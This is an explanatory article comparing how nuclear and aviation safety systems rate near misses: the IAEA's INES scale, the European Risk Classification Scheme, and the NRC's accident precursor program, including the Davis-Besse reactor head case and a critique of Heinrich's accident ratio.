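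The safety culture factor can raise a rating even when the plant came no closer to an accident. At one plant, a diesel generator failed a routine test and staff took it out of service for about six hours. The rules required them to test the other two safety trains immediately, but they did so only later, when both trains worked. A single failed diesel is normally Level 0, but the IAEA rates this event as Level 1 because staff broke the rules. The plant had been as safe as it would have been if they had done the tests on time. The higher level reflects what the lapse suggests about how people ran the plant, which may matter more for future events than for this one.

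Raters also have to judge safety culture quickly. The IAEA does not want them to investigate at length before giving a rating, so it asks whether they can make an immediate judgement and lets them revise a provisional rating later.

### Counting safety layers

Research reactors, fuel factories, particle accelerators and power reactors in cold shutdown differ too much to share one set of initiators, and some could never cause a large accident. For these facilities, the IAEA reintroduces potential severity. Raters first establish the maximum potential consequences, meaning the INES level of the worst accident physically possible if every relevant safeguard failed. They then count the independent safety layers that remained.

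| Safety layers remaining | Worst possible accident: Levels 5–7 | Worst possible accident: Levels 3–4 | Worst possible accident: Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Events that a plant's designers expected, and that fully working safeguards handled as planned, are Level 0 without any counting.

The maximum potential consequences depend on the type of work at the facility, not on the particular event. A small research reactor contains too little radioactive material for an accident to exceed Level 4, so a harmless event there can't be rated higher than Level 2. A fire or chemical explosion at a reprocessing plant could exceed Level 4. Raters assume that all the relevant safeguards fail, including ones that were never in doubt, so the maximum is more pessimistic than the worst credible outcome. The count of safety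 layers then has to correct for that pessimism.

A safety layer is a barrier, or a group of barriers, that is expected to fail about once in every 100 times the plant needs it. It may be a locked door, a cooling system, a written procedure, or an alarm that staff know how to answer and have time to act on. Deciding which barriers are independent is the difficult part. Two sensors that act through the same interlock make one layer, because a fault in the interlock disables both. Two pumps that can each provide all the cooling needed make two layers, unless they depend on a shared support system with no backup.

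Time to respond can also count as a safety layer. The IAEA gives two examples with the same type of reactor and the same fault. In each, the reactor is shut down, and water flowing through a single pipe with two valves removes the remaining heat. Faulty pressure sensors close the valves. An alarm sounds, operators confirm that the pressure reading is false and reopen the valves, and the temperature stays within its limits.

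In one case, the reactor had been shut down for a week and the cavity above it was flooded. The water would have taken ten hours to reach the operating limit, and staff had several ways of adding more. The IAEA treats that much time as a highly reliable safety layer in itself, so the event is Level 0. In the other case, the reactor had only just shut down and would have reached an unacceptable temperature in about an hour. Both valves had to reopen, and there was no time to repair one that stuck. That left a single ordinary safety layer, so the event is Level 3. Neither event had actual consequences or damaged equipment, so the three-level difference comes entirely from how close each came to an accident.

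Counting layers is quicker than calculating probabilities and needs much less data, but it is crude. A layer that fails once in 50 demands counts the same as one that fails once in 500. Two layers of the first kind have a 1 in 2,500 chance of both failing, and two of the second kind have a 1 in 250,000 chance, yet both pairs get the same count. The separate category for highly reliable layers helps only with exceptionally good safeguards, such as a reactor pressure vessel.

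### The ceiling at Level 3

The IAEA rates a harmless event no higher than Level 3, however close it came to an accident, because the event only made an accident more likely. That is one level below the rating for a single death from radiation. Harmless events get a Level 3 only at places where an accident of Level 5 or above was possible.

The ceiling makes the top of the scale easier to understand. Anyone who sees "Level 4" in a headline knows that the event actually affected people, the environment or the plant, and investigators can check how. Without the ceiling, a government might have to announce a "major accident" in which nothing was damaged.

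The drawback is that the scale can't distinguish bad near misses from very bad ones. Its design allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The expected severity of a near miss is the severity of the possible accident multiplied by the chance that every remaining safety layer fails. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, and each layer fails once in 100 demands, then each remaining layer takes two levels off the accident's rating. The last three columns below give the level that has the same expected severity.

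| Layers remaining | Chance that all fail if needed | INES rating | Possible accident: Level 5 | Possible accident: Level 6 | Possible accident: Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With one safety layer left, the official rating of Level 3 is about right if the accident would have been Level 5. If it would have been Level 7, the equivalent rating is Level 5, so the official one is too low by a factor of about 100. If Level 4 stands for one death, Level 7 stands for 1,000. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths is ten expected deaths, yet the event is rated below an accident that killed one person.

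This arithmetic is only illustrative. The steps between levels can't be exactly tenfold, and the chances apply only if something happens that the layers are needed to stop. If a safeguard was missing but nothing happened that required it, an accident was less likely than the table suggests. The estimate also depends on the value judgement behind any expected-harm figure. Still, the gap at the top is large enough that the ceiling must sometimes reverse the ranking of two events.

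The ceiling also gives different kinds of events the same rating. Level 3 includes the plant that lost all power after the tornado, where a danger to a whole region never materialized. It also includes a case in which a radioactive source that had fallen out of its equipment severely burned a worker's hand. The European aviation scheme avoids this problem by ignoring the outcome.

The same ambiguity affects lower levels. The IAEA's public list for 2026 includes two events at Level 2. At a French hospital in February, a staff member was contaminated while preparing for a scan. At Spain's Cofrentes nuclear plant in May, valves that isolate the main steam lines were out of order for longer than the rules allow. The first event exposed a person to radioactive material and the second weakened a safeguard, but both have the same rating, so officials have to explain the difference in words.

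Another objection is that raters have too much discretion. For a reactor at power, half of the 12 combinations in which an initiator occurred offer a choice of two levels. The reduction for a defect has no fixed size, and the increase for safety culture depends on an early impression. Two careful raters could follow every rule and still differ by a level, which is a tenfold difference in severity if the scale is taken literally. The worked examples reduce this discretion by showing how the IAEA would decide particular cases, but they can't cover every event.

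The way INES credits weakened safeguards matters little to someone who wants to know whether a local plant has hurt anyone. It matters a good deal to someone deciding which events to investigate first, but the IAEA doesn't offer INES for that purpose or for managing emergencies. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), the IAEA's guide for national officials, explains that emergency teams act in advance to protect people, while raters grade events afterwards. If an accident is still developing and a large release is possible but hasn't happened, the provisional rating normally reflects only what has happened so far. Officials who waited for a high rating before evacuating people would therefore be waiting until the harm had occurred.

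### Exclusions and the current edition

The IAEA limits INES to safety in civil uses of radiation, and excludes security events and malicious acts intended to expose people to radiation. If a saboteur had closed the four spray valves, the scale would not have applied, even though the reactor would have been just as unprotected for those 18 days. The exclusion is not absolute, since INES covers the theft of radioactive sources. In one example, unauthorised people were suspected of taking a cobalt source from a closed hospital, and the event is rated Level 3.

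The rating method would be hard to apply to sabotage. Its frequencies describe how often initiators arise by accident, and its layers are supposed to fail independently. A saboteur can choose the initiator, wait until a safeguard is out of service and disable several layers together, so the chance that three remaining layers all fail might be much higher than 1 in a million.

The scale also leaves out accidents unrelated to radiation, such as a worker's fatal fall at a nuclear plant, and harm to patients from medical radiation.

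These rules come from the 2008 edition of the manual, which still seems to be current. The NRC's directive *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026) requires American staff to use that edition. In April 2018, participants from 51 countries met to review a draft replacement. According to the IAEA (2018), the draft took account of the 2011 Fukushima accident, updated the technical data behind the criteria and added a chapter on communicating with the public. The changes the IAEA described did not include raising or removing the ceiling at Level 3.

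## How European aviation scores the accident that nearly happened

Under the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), a near miss can score higher than a fatal accident because the scheme has no ceiling like the one in INES. National aviation authorities in the European Union use it to score the occurrences that airlines, airports, air traffic control and others report to them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires them to work out the worst likely accident an occurrence could have become and how close it came to that accident. The regulation has applied since January 2021, but EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) dates the duty to use the scheme from January 2023.

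EASA explains the need for the scheme by comparing two events. A near collision between two aircraft in flight is officially classed as a "serious incident", while a ground vehicle hitting an aircraft and substantially damaging it is classed as an "accident", which sounds worse even though the near collision was far more dangerous.

### From an occurrence to a letter

The analyst first chooses the type of accident that the occurrence could have become. EASA lists ten types, which it calls key risk areas. They include collisions in the air, collisions on the runway, fires, "excursions", where an aircraft leaves the runway, and "aircraft upset", where an aircraft strays so far from normal flight that it might crash. Another type covers deliberate interference, including cyberattacks, which INES mostly leaves out.

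The analyst then estimates how many people could have died, based mainly on the size of the aircraft and what was underneath it. This estimate determines the severity letter.

| Letter | Possible deaths | What qualifies | Value if the accident happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | An airliner for more than 100 passengers, a freighter of that size, or any aircraft over a heavily populated area | 1,000,000 |
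| S | 20–100 | A medium-sized certified aircraft | 500,000 |
| M | 2–19 | A small certified aircraft | 100,000 |
| I | 1 | An uncertified aircraft | 10,000 |
| E | 0 | Injuries only | 1,000 |

There is also a letter A, with a value of zero, for occurrences that could not have led to an accident.

Because the letter depends on the size of the aircraft, accidents with the same number of deaths can get very different scores. European airlines had three fatal accidents in 2024, and each killed one person. In one, a Boeing 737 cargo plane crashed onto a house near an airport. The crash has a value of 1,000,000, because a 737 seats more than 100 people as an airliner. In another, a person on the ground died in an aircraft engine, reportedly by suicide. That accident has a value of 10,000, because only one person could have died.

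The type of accident also limits the letter. An excursion can't be rated worse than S, and ground damage can't be rated worse than M, even if the aircraft is full. These rules don't settle the score for the ground vehicle in EASA's example. Nobody was likely to die, so the annex's table gives the event an E. But the annex describes E as minor damage to an aircraft and I as substantial damage, so the collision could score either 1,000 or 10,000.

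### Counting from the barrier that held

To measure how close an occurrence came to becoming an accident, the analyst identifies the barrier that stopped it. The scheme arranges its barriers in order, from the design of the aircraft to last-minute recovery and luck. The stopping barrier counts, and so does every later barrier that the analyst knows or assumes was still available. Earlier barriers don't count, because the occurrence had already got past them.

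The analyst adds up the weights of these barriers and converts the sum into a barrier score. A sum of 1 or 2 gives a score of 1, a sum of 3 or 4 gives a score of 2, and so on up to a score of 9. A score of 0 means no barriers were left and the accident happened. The table below shows the result for an event with severity X, assuming every barrier after the one that prevented the accident remained.

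| Stopping barrier | Weight | Sum of weights | Barrier score | Value for severity X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | 17 | 9 | 0.001 |
| Tactical planning | 2 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Situational awareness and action | 2 | 7 | 4 | 100 |
| Warning systems | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Late recovery | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100,000 |
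| Protections, including luck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| None | | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An eighth barrier, "low energy occurrence", has a weight of 1 and applies only to ground damage, excursions and injuries.

The letter and the barrier score together identify a cell in the ERCS matrix, such as X3. Each cell has a numerical value and a colour, which is red for values of 5,000 or more, yellow for 50 to 1,000, and green for 10 or less. ICAO suggests that safety staff investigate red occurrences immediately, consider investigating yellow ones, and keep green ones in the database for later analysis.

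### Three worked cases

Suppose two airliners, each with more than 100 people aboard, are flying towards each other at the same height. Nobody notices until one crew sees the other aircraft and dives out of the way. The possible accident is a mid-air collision with more than 100 deaths, so the severity is X. Late recovery stopped it, which has a weight of 1, and the analyst assumes that protections remained, which adds another 1. The weights add up to 2, which gives a barrier score of 1. The near miss is therefore rated X1, which has a value of 100,000 and is coloured red.

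Now suppose a collision warning sounds in the cockpit earlier and the crew follows its instructions. The severity is still X. The warning system has a weight of 3, and late recovery and protections, which are still available, have a weight of 1 each. The sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which gives a barrier score of 3. The result is X3, which has a value of 1,000 and is coloured yellow.

In the third case, a pilot flying alone in an uncertified light aircraft crashes and dies. Only one death was possible and no barrier was left, so the accident is rated I0, with a value of 10,000 and the colour red.

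The first near miss hurt nobody but scores ten times as high as the fatal accident. The second scores only a tenth as high as the accident, even though it involved the same two airliners as the first.

The light aircraft's score depends on its certification. If the pilot had been alone in a certified four-seater, the annex's category for small certified aircraft would give M0, or 100,000, the same score as the first near miss. With only one person aboard, the analyst could instead argue for I0, which also covers any situation with a single possible death.

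### What the values assume

The values make sense if every 10,000 points represents one death. The letter I then stands for one death, M for ten, S for 50 and X for 100. If each step in the barrier score makes the accident ten times less likely, the value is expected harm, *p* × *C*, in different units. The first near miss had a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths, or ten expected deaths. The second had a 1 in 1,000 chance, or 0.1 expected deaths.

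This is an interpretation, because the annex doesn't explain where its numbers come from or give failure rates for the barriers. It also understates the largest accidents. A collision between two full airliners could kill 300 or more people, but it gets the same severity rating as the loss of one aircraft with 101 aboard.

Two points of weight equal roughly one step, so the weights imply a failure rate for each barrier. Aircraft design, with a weight of 5, would fail about once in 300 times, a warning system about once in 30, and late recovery about once in three. INES instead applies the same assumed rate, about once in 100 times, to every ordinary safety layer.

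If each step made an accident only three times less likely, rather than the assumed ten, the first near miss would score about 333,000 and the second about 37,000, and both would outrank the fatal accident. The first outranks it as long as the chance of a collision was greater than 1 in 100, which seems likely for two jets that only a last-second dive kept apart. Whether the second also outranks it depends on the assumed factor.

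### Assumptions about untested barriers

Barriers after the one that stopped the accident were never needed, so the analyst often has to guess whether they would have worked. In the first near miss, the guess about protections doesn't affect the barrier score, which is 1 whether the sum is 2 with them or 1 without them. In the second, leaving out protections lowers the sum from 5 to 4, which moves the event from X3 to X2. Its value rises tenfold, to 10,000, and its colour changes from yellow to red.

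A wrong guess matters more when the barrier has a higher weight. Suppose an air traffic controller notices the two airliners early and turns one away, so situational awareness stops the event and the cockpit warning is never needed. If the analyst assumes the warning would have worked, the sum is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, which gives X4 and a value of 100. If the analyst assumes it would have failed, the sum is 4, which gives X2 and a value of 10,000. The assumption about the unused warning therefore changes the event's value by a factor of 100.

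The annex allows either assumption and has no rule for choosing between them. It lets the analyst assume a barrier failed even with little or no information about it. Checking the equipment afterwards would settle some cases, but nobody can check whether a pilot would have looked out of the window in time.

The industry working group Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) devised Event Risk Classification, which ICAO teaches and the European scheme draws on. The ARMS method gives analysts more freedom, because they make one overall judgement of whether the remaining barriers were effective, limited, minimal or not effective. ICAO considers the European scheme less prone to bias because it standardises how analysts judge severity and probability. With the European scheme's fixed weights, analysts don't have to judge how strong each barrier is, but an excellent warning system gets the same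 weight as a barely adequate one. Studies of raters would be needed to show whether analysts agree more often under the European scheme.

### Luck as a barrier

The scheme counts luck under "protections". If the two airliners had passed 50 metres apart without either crew noticing, luck would have been the barrier that stopped a collision. That barrier has a weight of 1, so the event would score X1, the same as the last-second dive. The ARMS method rates such events more severely, putting those in which only "pure luck or exceptional skills" prevented an accident in the same class as the accident itself. The dive might belong in that class too.

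Including luck is reasonable if the aim is to measure how close the aircraft came to colliding. Two aircraft whose paths cross collide only if they reach the same point at almost exactly the same moment, so most would miss even if nobody did anything. A rating that ignored luck would treat all those misses as collisions.

But a safety authority also wants to know how much of the safety system was left, and luck, which nobody can inspect, repair or train people to use, isn't part of that system. In the second near miss, assuming that luck remained cuts the value from 10,000 to 1,000, even though the warning system had already separated the aircraft and luck wasn't needed.

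### The most likely accident or the worst likely one

The regulation gives two descriptions of the accident to be scored, and they can refer to different accidents. Article 3 uses the phrase "worst likely accident outcome", while the annex requires the analyst to choose the "most likely type of accident".

For example, an airliner with 150 passengers flies into severe turbulence and a flight attendant breaks a leg. The most likely type of accident is the injury that happened, which is classed as "other injuries". If no death was possible, the score is E0, with a value of 1,000. The worst likely accident might instead be a loss of control that kills everyone aboard, which has severity X. If the remaining barriers were strong enough for a barrier score of 5, the score is X5, with a value of 10. Choosing the worse accident therefore lowers the value a hundredfold and changes the colour from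 yellow to green.

This happens because the scheme scores only one outcome. An analyst could calculate both scores and keep the higher one, but the annex doesn't require this.

The two phrases can be reconciled if the analyst chooses the most likely type of accident and then assumes the worst likely number of deaths for that type. EASA's safety review describes severity in roughly this way. However, EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* (2026) refers to "worst likely key risk areas", which applies "worst" to the type of accident as well.

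### Serious incidents and runway incursions

Older aviation categories also reflect how close an event came to being an accident, but they generally leave out how severe that accident could have been. ICAO's definition of a serious incident requires only a high probability of an accident, so a near collision can qualify whether it involves two gliders or two full airliners.

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses four categories for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. In Category A, the people involved narrowly avoided a collision. Category B events had a significant potential for a collision, and someone may have had to react quickly. Category C events left ample time or distance to avoid a collision. Category D events, such as a vehicle straying onto an empty runway, had no immediate safety consequences.

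These categories therefore measure only closeness. A narrow miss on a runway is in Category A whether it involves two small training aircraft or two airliners. If both events have a barrier score of 1, the European scheme rates the trainers M1, with a value of 10,000, and the airliners X1, with a value of 100,000. The American categories are easier to apply and are enough for judging how well an airport keeps aircraft apart, but they are less useful for deciding whether a busy training airfield or an international hub needs attention first.

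### What changes when EASA ranks by score

EASA used an early version of the scheme before the regulation existed. Werfelman (2017), in *Keeping Score*, reports the results for accidents and serious incidents involving European airlines in 2015 and 2016. Runway excursions had the highest total score, with 14 high-risk occurrences, and aircraft upset was second, with 12. Over ten years, aircraft upset had caused six fatal accidents and runway excursions only one, so ranking by fatal accidents would have reversed their order.

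Neither ranking is clearly better. The fatal accident counts, six and one, are small and cover a much longer period than the scores. But the scores, unlike the counts, depend on assumptions about what might have happened. EASA cautioned that the total was "not a risk estimation per se" but an indication of how far events had been from the worst outcome.

Scoring events by risk can also show safety getting worse in a year when the number of events fell. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that European airlines had 114 accidents and serious incidents in 2017, down from 125 in 2016. But 103 of the 114 were in EASA's higher-risk group, more than in any other year since 2013.

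The more recent figures also cover ordinary incidents, where the scheme has its largest effect. EASA's data for all kinds of aviation in 2023 and 2024 include about 17,700 records scored X3 or X4, both of which are yellow. Only 125 of them were accidents or serious incidents, so a ranking based on those two traditional classes would omit more than 99% of these elevated-risk records.

For airlines and business jets over the same two years, aircraft upset had the highest total score, followed by collisions in the air and collisions on the runway. In a count of airline accidents and serious incidents from 2020 to 2024, failures of systems other than the engines ranked first. The two lists are not strictly comparable, because the count describes what happened and the scores describe what could have happened. Equipment failures are common, but aircraft have backups for many systems, so presumably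 few of these failures came close to a disaster.

The totals depend heavily on a small number of events. Nearly 95,000 of the records for 2023 and 2024 have scores of X7, X8 or X9. Under EASA's values, they add up to about 3,200 points, less than a third of a single X2. If a wrong assumption about one barrier leads an analyst to score a near collision X1 instead of X2, the total for collisions in the air rises by 90,000 points, far more than all those minor reports combined.

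European authorities also scored only 46% of the roughly 690,000 occurrences they recorded in those two years. They left the score blank for 41% and marked the other 13% as pending, and one country accounted for almost all the pending records. The ranking for airlines and business jets uses about 65,000 records out of more than 141,000. Aircraft upset has moved into first place since the previous year's review, which EASA attributes partly to changes in how many records had complete scores. The new order is therefore weak evidence that the dangers changed.

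Some of the recorded scores are hard to believe. Authorities scored about one in five accidents and serious incidents green, which EASA says it would not expect. A completed accident with a barrier score of 0 is always at least yellow, and a serious incident is supposed to have come close to an accident. Some of the green scores may come from analysts who compared a real injury with a remote catastrophe, as in the turbulence example. Conversely, authorities gave yellow scores of X3 or X4 to 1,555 occurrences that they had classed as having no safety effect.

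## What precursors show about the chance of an accident

The European aviation scheme infers how close an event came to an accident from barriers with fixed weights. The NRC's precursor program calculates this with a computer model of the plant where the event happened. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors as they appeared. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the NRC set up the program that summer. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the main aim was to estimate the risk from all operating reactors together, not from any one of them.

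### Calculating closeness with a plant model

A plant's risk model consists of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initiator, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree breaks a system's failure down into smaller failures, such as a diesel generator that won't start or an operator who misses a step, each with its own probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence of events. Adding up the chances of all the sequences that end with a damaged core gives the total chance of core damage.

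To rate a real event, the analyst changes the inputs. Whatever failed gets a probability of 1, and everything else keeps its normal failure rate. If an initiator occurred, it also gets a probability of 1. The result is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = *P*(core damage, given the initiator and the observed failures)

For equipment that was out of order when no initiator occurred, let *F*₁ be the yearly frequency of core damage with the equipment out of order, *F*₀ the normal frequency, and *T* the duration in years. The increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) is then approximately:

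ΔCDP ≈ (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T*

The approximation works as long as the result is small. Subtracting *F*₀ removes the risk that the plant would have run anyway.

An invented plant shows how the formulas work. It loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average. If the grid fails and no diesel generator works, there is a 0.3 chance that power won't return in time to save the core. When the diesels are in normal condition, they all fail together once in 1,000 demands.

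| Situation | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| All diesels out for a month, grid holds | 0.03 × 1/12 × 0.3 | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| All diesels out for a day, grid holds | 0.03 × 1/365 × 0.3 | About 2.5 in 100,000 |
| Grid fails while all diesels are out | 1 × 1 × 0.3 | 3 in 10 |
| Grid fails and all diesels start | 1 × 0.001 × 0.3 | 3 in 10,000 |

The first two rows leave out the normal risk, which is less than one in a million for a whole month. INES would probably rate both outages at Level 3, but in this table the longer one is 30 times as serious. If the grid fails during the outage, the figure is 400 times that of the month-long outage. In the last row every safeguard worked, but the result is still well above zero because the analyst gives the diesels no credit for having started.

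Analysts also have to decide whether operators could have repaired the equipment or worked around it. The NRC counts such a recovery only if it was a real option at the time. It asks plant owners for evidence that written procedures existed, that operators had trained on them and that there was enough time to act. This prevents owners from claiming credit for a recovery they thought of only afterwards.

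### Thresholds and recent results

The program's usual threshold is one in a million. The NRC calls an event an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" precursor at one in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. The month-long outage in the example is therefore important but just below the threshold for significant.

The threshold for an initiator is either one in a million or the plant's CCDP for a permanent loss of both the normal water supply to the steam generators and the condenser that removes their heat, whichever is higher. At many plants the second figure is higher. This rule is meant to screen out routine shutdowns, but it makes the count of precursors depend on the plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off some of its outside power. The NRC calculated a CCDP of 6 in a million,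 below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event isn't a precursor. A loss of grid power at South Texas in July is a precursor even though its CCDP was lower, at 4 in a million.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from plant owners. Initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that no owner had filed a report on. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators. One faulty generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania appears twice because the NRC counts precursors separately for each reactor. The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

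From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program. The NRC found no statistically significant trend in their rate and takes this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. But with an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance alone would often produce a year with five or ten, so the test could miss a moderate rise in the underlying rate. Precursors involving diesel generators did become more common, with 16 in three years, equal to the program's record.

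The NRC also adds up the probabilities to get the total risk from precursors. Two of the 74, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total.

### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In February 2002 workers inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found leaks in three of the nozzles where control rods pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only the thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres). The owner's investigation concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

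The lining held and nobody was hurt. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates the increase in core damage probability at 6 in 1,000 for the year before the discovery.

That calculation included two other faults besides the lid. If a reactor vessel leaks, pumps first inject water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they recirculate the water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Later in 2002 the owner found that loose paint and other debris could have clogged the screen over this sump. It also found that debris could have damaged the high-pressure pumps. Both problems dated from the plant's construction.

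The analysts first estimated how likely the lid was to fail. They asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier, combined the answers with estimates of how fast it grew, and simulated many possible histories. For each history, they checked whether the remaining metal would have burst and, if so, how large the hole would have been.

| Size of leak | Normal chance in a year | Chance with the corroded lid |
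|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 2,000 | 17 in 100 |
| Medium | 1 in 25,000 | 1.5 in 100 |
| Large | 1 in 200,000 | 3 in 100 |

Together these give roughly a one in five chance of a leak during the year. A leak would not usually have damaged the core, because the emergency cooling would probably have worked. After a large leak, the analysts assumed a 0.2 chance that the sump would fail and a 0.8 chance that operators could not recover it. The chance of a large leak followed by both failures was therefore 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048, about four-fifths of the final figure.

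The combination of faults was much more dangerous than the sump problem alone. With a sound lid, the NRC's best estimate of the risk from the sump problem was only a few in a million. The inspection program rated each fault separately, giving the lid a red, the sump a yellow and the pumps a white. Those colours didn't show that the two lesser faults were in the system that would be needed if the lid gave way.

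The figure of 6 in 1,000 is uncertain. When the analysts varied their assumptions about the sump, the result ranged from a few in 1,000 to nearly one in ten. They considered new information unlikely to change the conclusions much, and every result in that range would still make this a significant precursor. But the evidence is too weak to rank this event precisely against, say, one at 3 in 1,000.

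INES rates Davis-Besse at Level 3, the highest level the scale allows for an event that did no harm. The precursor program has no such ceiling. In 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The program gives that fire a core damage probability of 0.4, more than 60 times the figure for Davis-Besse.

### Paths that are missing from the model

Before 2002, a risk model of Davis-Besse would have given little warning that the lid could fail. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says that the accidents considered in designing such plants did not explicitly include failure of the lid through acid corrosion. After the discovery, analysts had to raise the model's frequency of leaks and add a path in which a pressure surge during some other disturbance bursts the lining. They put the chance of such a burst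 at 0.002 after an ordinary disturbance and 0.019 in a complete loss of power.

A precursor calculation can therefore rate an unexpected problem only after somebody has found it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's resident inspector was shown a photograph of visible signs, rust and boric acid on the lid, during a refuelling stop in 2000. GAO (2004), the audit agency of the US Congress, later published the photograph. An analyst given it at the time could not have used it in the calculation, because the model had no accident path that matched it.

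The missing path matters less if, as the NRC maintains, the consequences of a failure in the corroded area would have stayed within regulatory limits. The NRC's reason is that plants are designed to cope with larger breaks in the cooling pipes. This is reasonable for a plant whose emergency cooling works, but the sump and pumps at Davis-Besse made that doubtful.

The models have other known gaps. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only by the end of 2017, and high winds in 2020. Most models still leave out fires inside the plant, floods inside the plant or both, although a fire caused the highest-rated precursor on record. Analysts do rate a fire that shuts down a reactor, but the gap affects how they rate equipment that is out of order when there has been no fire. For example, if a backup cooling pump is broken, the analyst should consider whether a fire could disable the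 other pumps that do the same job. Without a fire model, the analyst looks for relevant scenarios in the plant owner's studies and judges whether they would raise the fault's rating above the threshold.

The model leaves out some faults. Owners don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system with several, and the program excludes security events. When analysts look for other faults that overlapped with the one they are rating, they search back no more than a year. These omissions all make the program's total too low, as do paths missing from the model.

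### Counting the same danger twice

Adding up precursors can also make the total too high, because an accident that requires two failures has two kinds of precursor, one for each failure. *The Analysis of Accident Precursors and Near Misses* (Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh, 1990) examines this problem, known as double counting.

Suppose that 1,000 years of operation at plants like the invented one include 30 losses of grid power. The diesels are all out of order for one year in total, but never when the grid fails. Each loss of grid power has a core damage probability of 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, so the 30 add up to 0.009. The diesel outages add 0.03 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.009, which brings the total to 0.018.

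The correct figure is half that. The grid fails 0.03 times a year, the diesels fail in one of every 1,000 grid failures, and power comes back too late in 30% of those cases. Over 1,000 years, that gives 0.009 expected accidents. Either set of precursors alone gives this figure. Adding them counts the same possible accident twice, once from the grid failures and once from the diesel failures.

Double counting doesn't make the rating of a single event wrong. The month-long outage carried a risk of 7.5 in 10,000. The error comes from treating the sum of such ratings as an estimate of how many accidents to expect. A trend in the sum can still be useful if the amount of double counting stays about the same from year to year.

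The NRC's guidance addresses another kind of double counting, which occurs within a single rating. The NRC's models assume that each diesel generator is out for maintenance about 1.5% of the time. If one diesel was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 hours of that period, adding the 15 hours separately would count them twice, because the model already includes about 32 hours. If one diesel was broken for 15 days and the other was in maintenance for seven of them, the 1.5% average is far too low. The analyst then calculates the risk separately for the eight days with one diesel out and the seven days with both out, and adds the two results.

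### A rough check against the accident record

If the precursor program's probabilities are about right and double counting is small, their sum should be close to the number of accidents that happened.

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors from 1969 to 2023, and their probabilities add up to about 1.06. Over the same period, one commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island, had a core damage accident of the kind the program is about. The NRC leaves that accident off the list because the core was damaged.

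The match is encouraging but proves little. Two events, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, account for 0.7 of the 1.06. One accident is also compatible with an expected number between about 0.03 and 5.6. The analysts made their calculations after Three Mile Island, and the NRC acknowledges that the simplified methods it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some events. The comparison would have revealed an overestimate by a factor of 100, but not one by a factor of three.

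The distribution over time is more informative. Precursors before Three Mile Island contribute about 0.95 to the total, and those from the more than four decades since add only about 0.11. Better methods may explain part of the fall. However, early screening missed many failures of single pieces of equipment, so the recorded number of smaller precursors in the 1970s and 1980s is probably too low. The NRC concludes that American plants have become much safer, but cautions that precursor data should be only one input to that judgement.

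### Heinrich's ratio

Outside the nuclear industry, people often claim more broadly that harmless events of any kind predict serious ones. This idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man, who wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

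Heinrich's numbers have a weak basis. He worked from insurance and company records, which are a poor source for accidents that injured nobody, and he admitted that few data on such accidents existed. Fred Manuele reported in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can find the original records and that Heinrich's description of the study changed between editions of his book. "Major injury" also meant little more than an injury reported to an insurer or compensation board, and most of these were nowhere near fatal.

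Other studies have found different ratios. In 1969 Frank Bird examined about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 events with no visible loss for every serious injury. The ratio at a workplace depends on what people do there, because a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a fall on an office floor.

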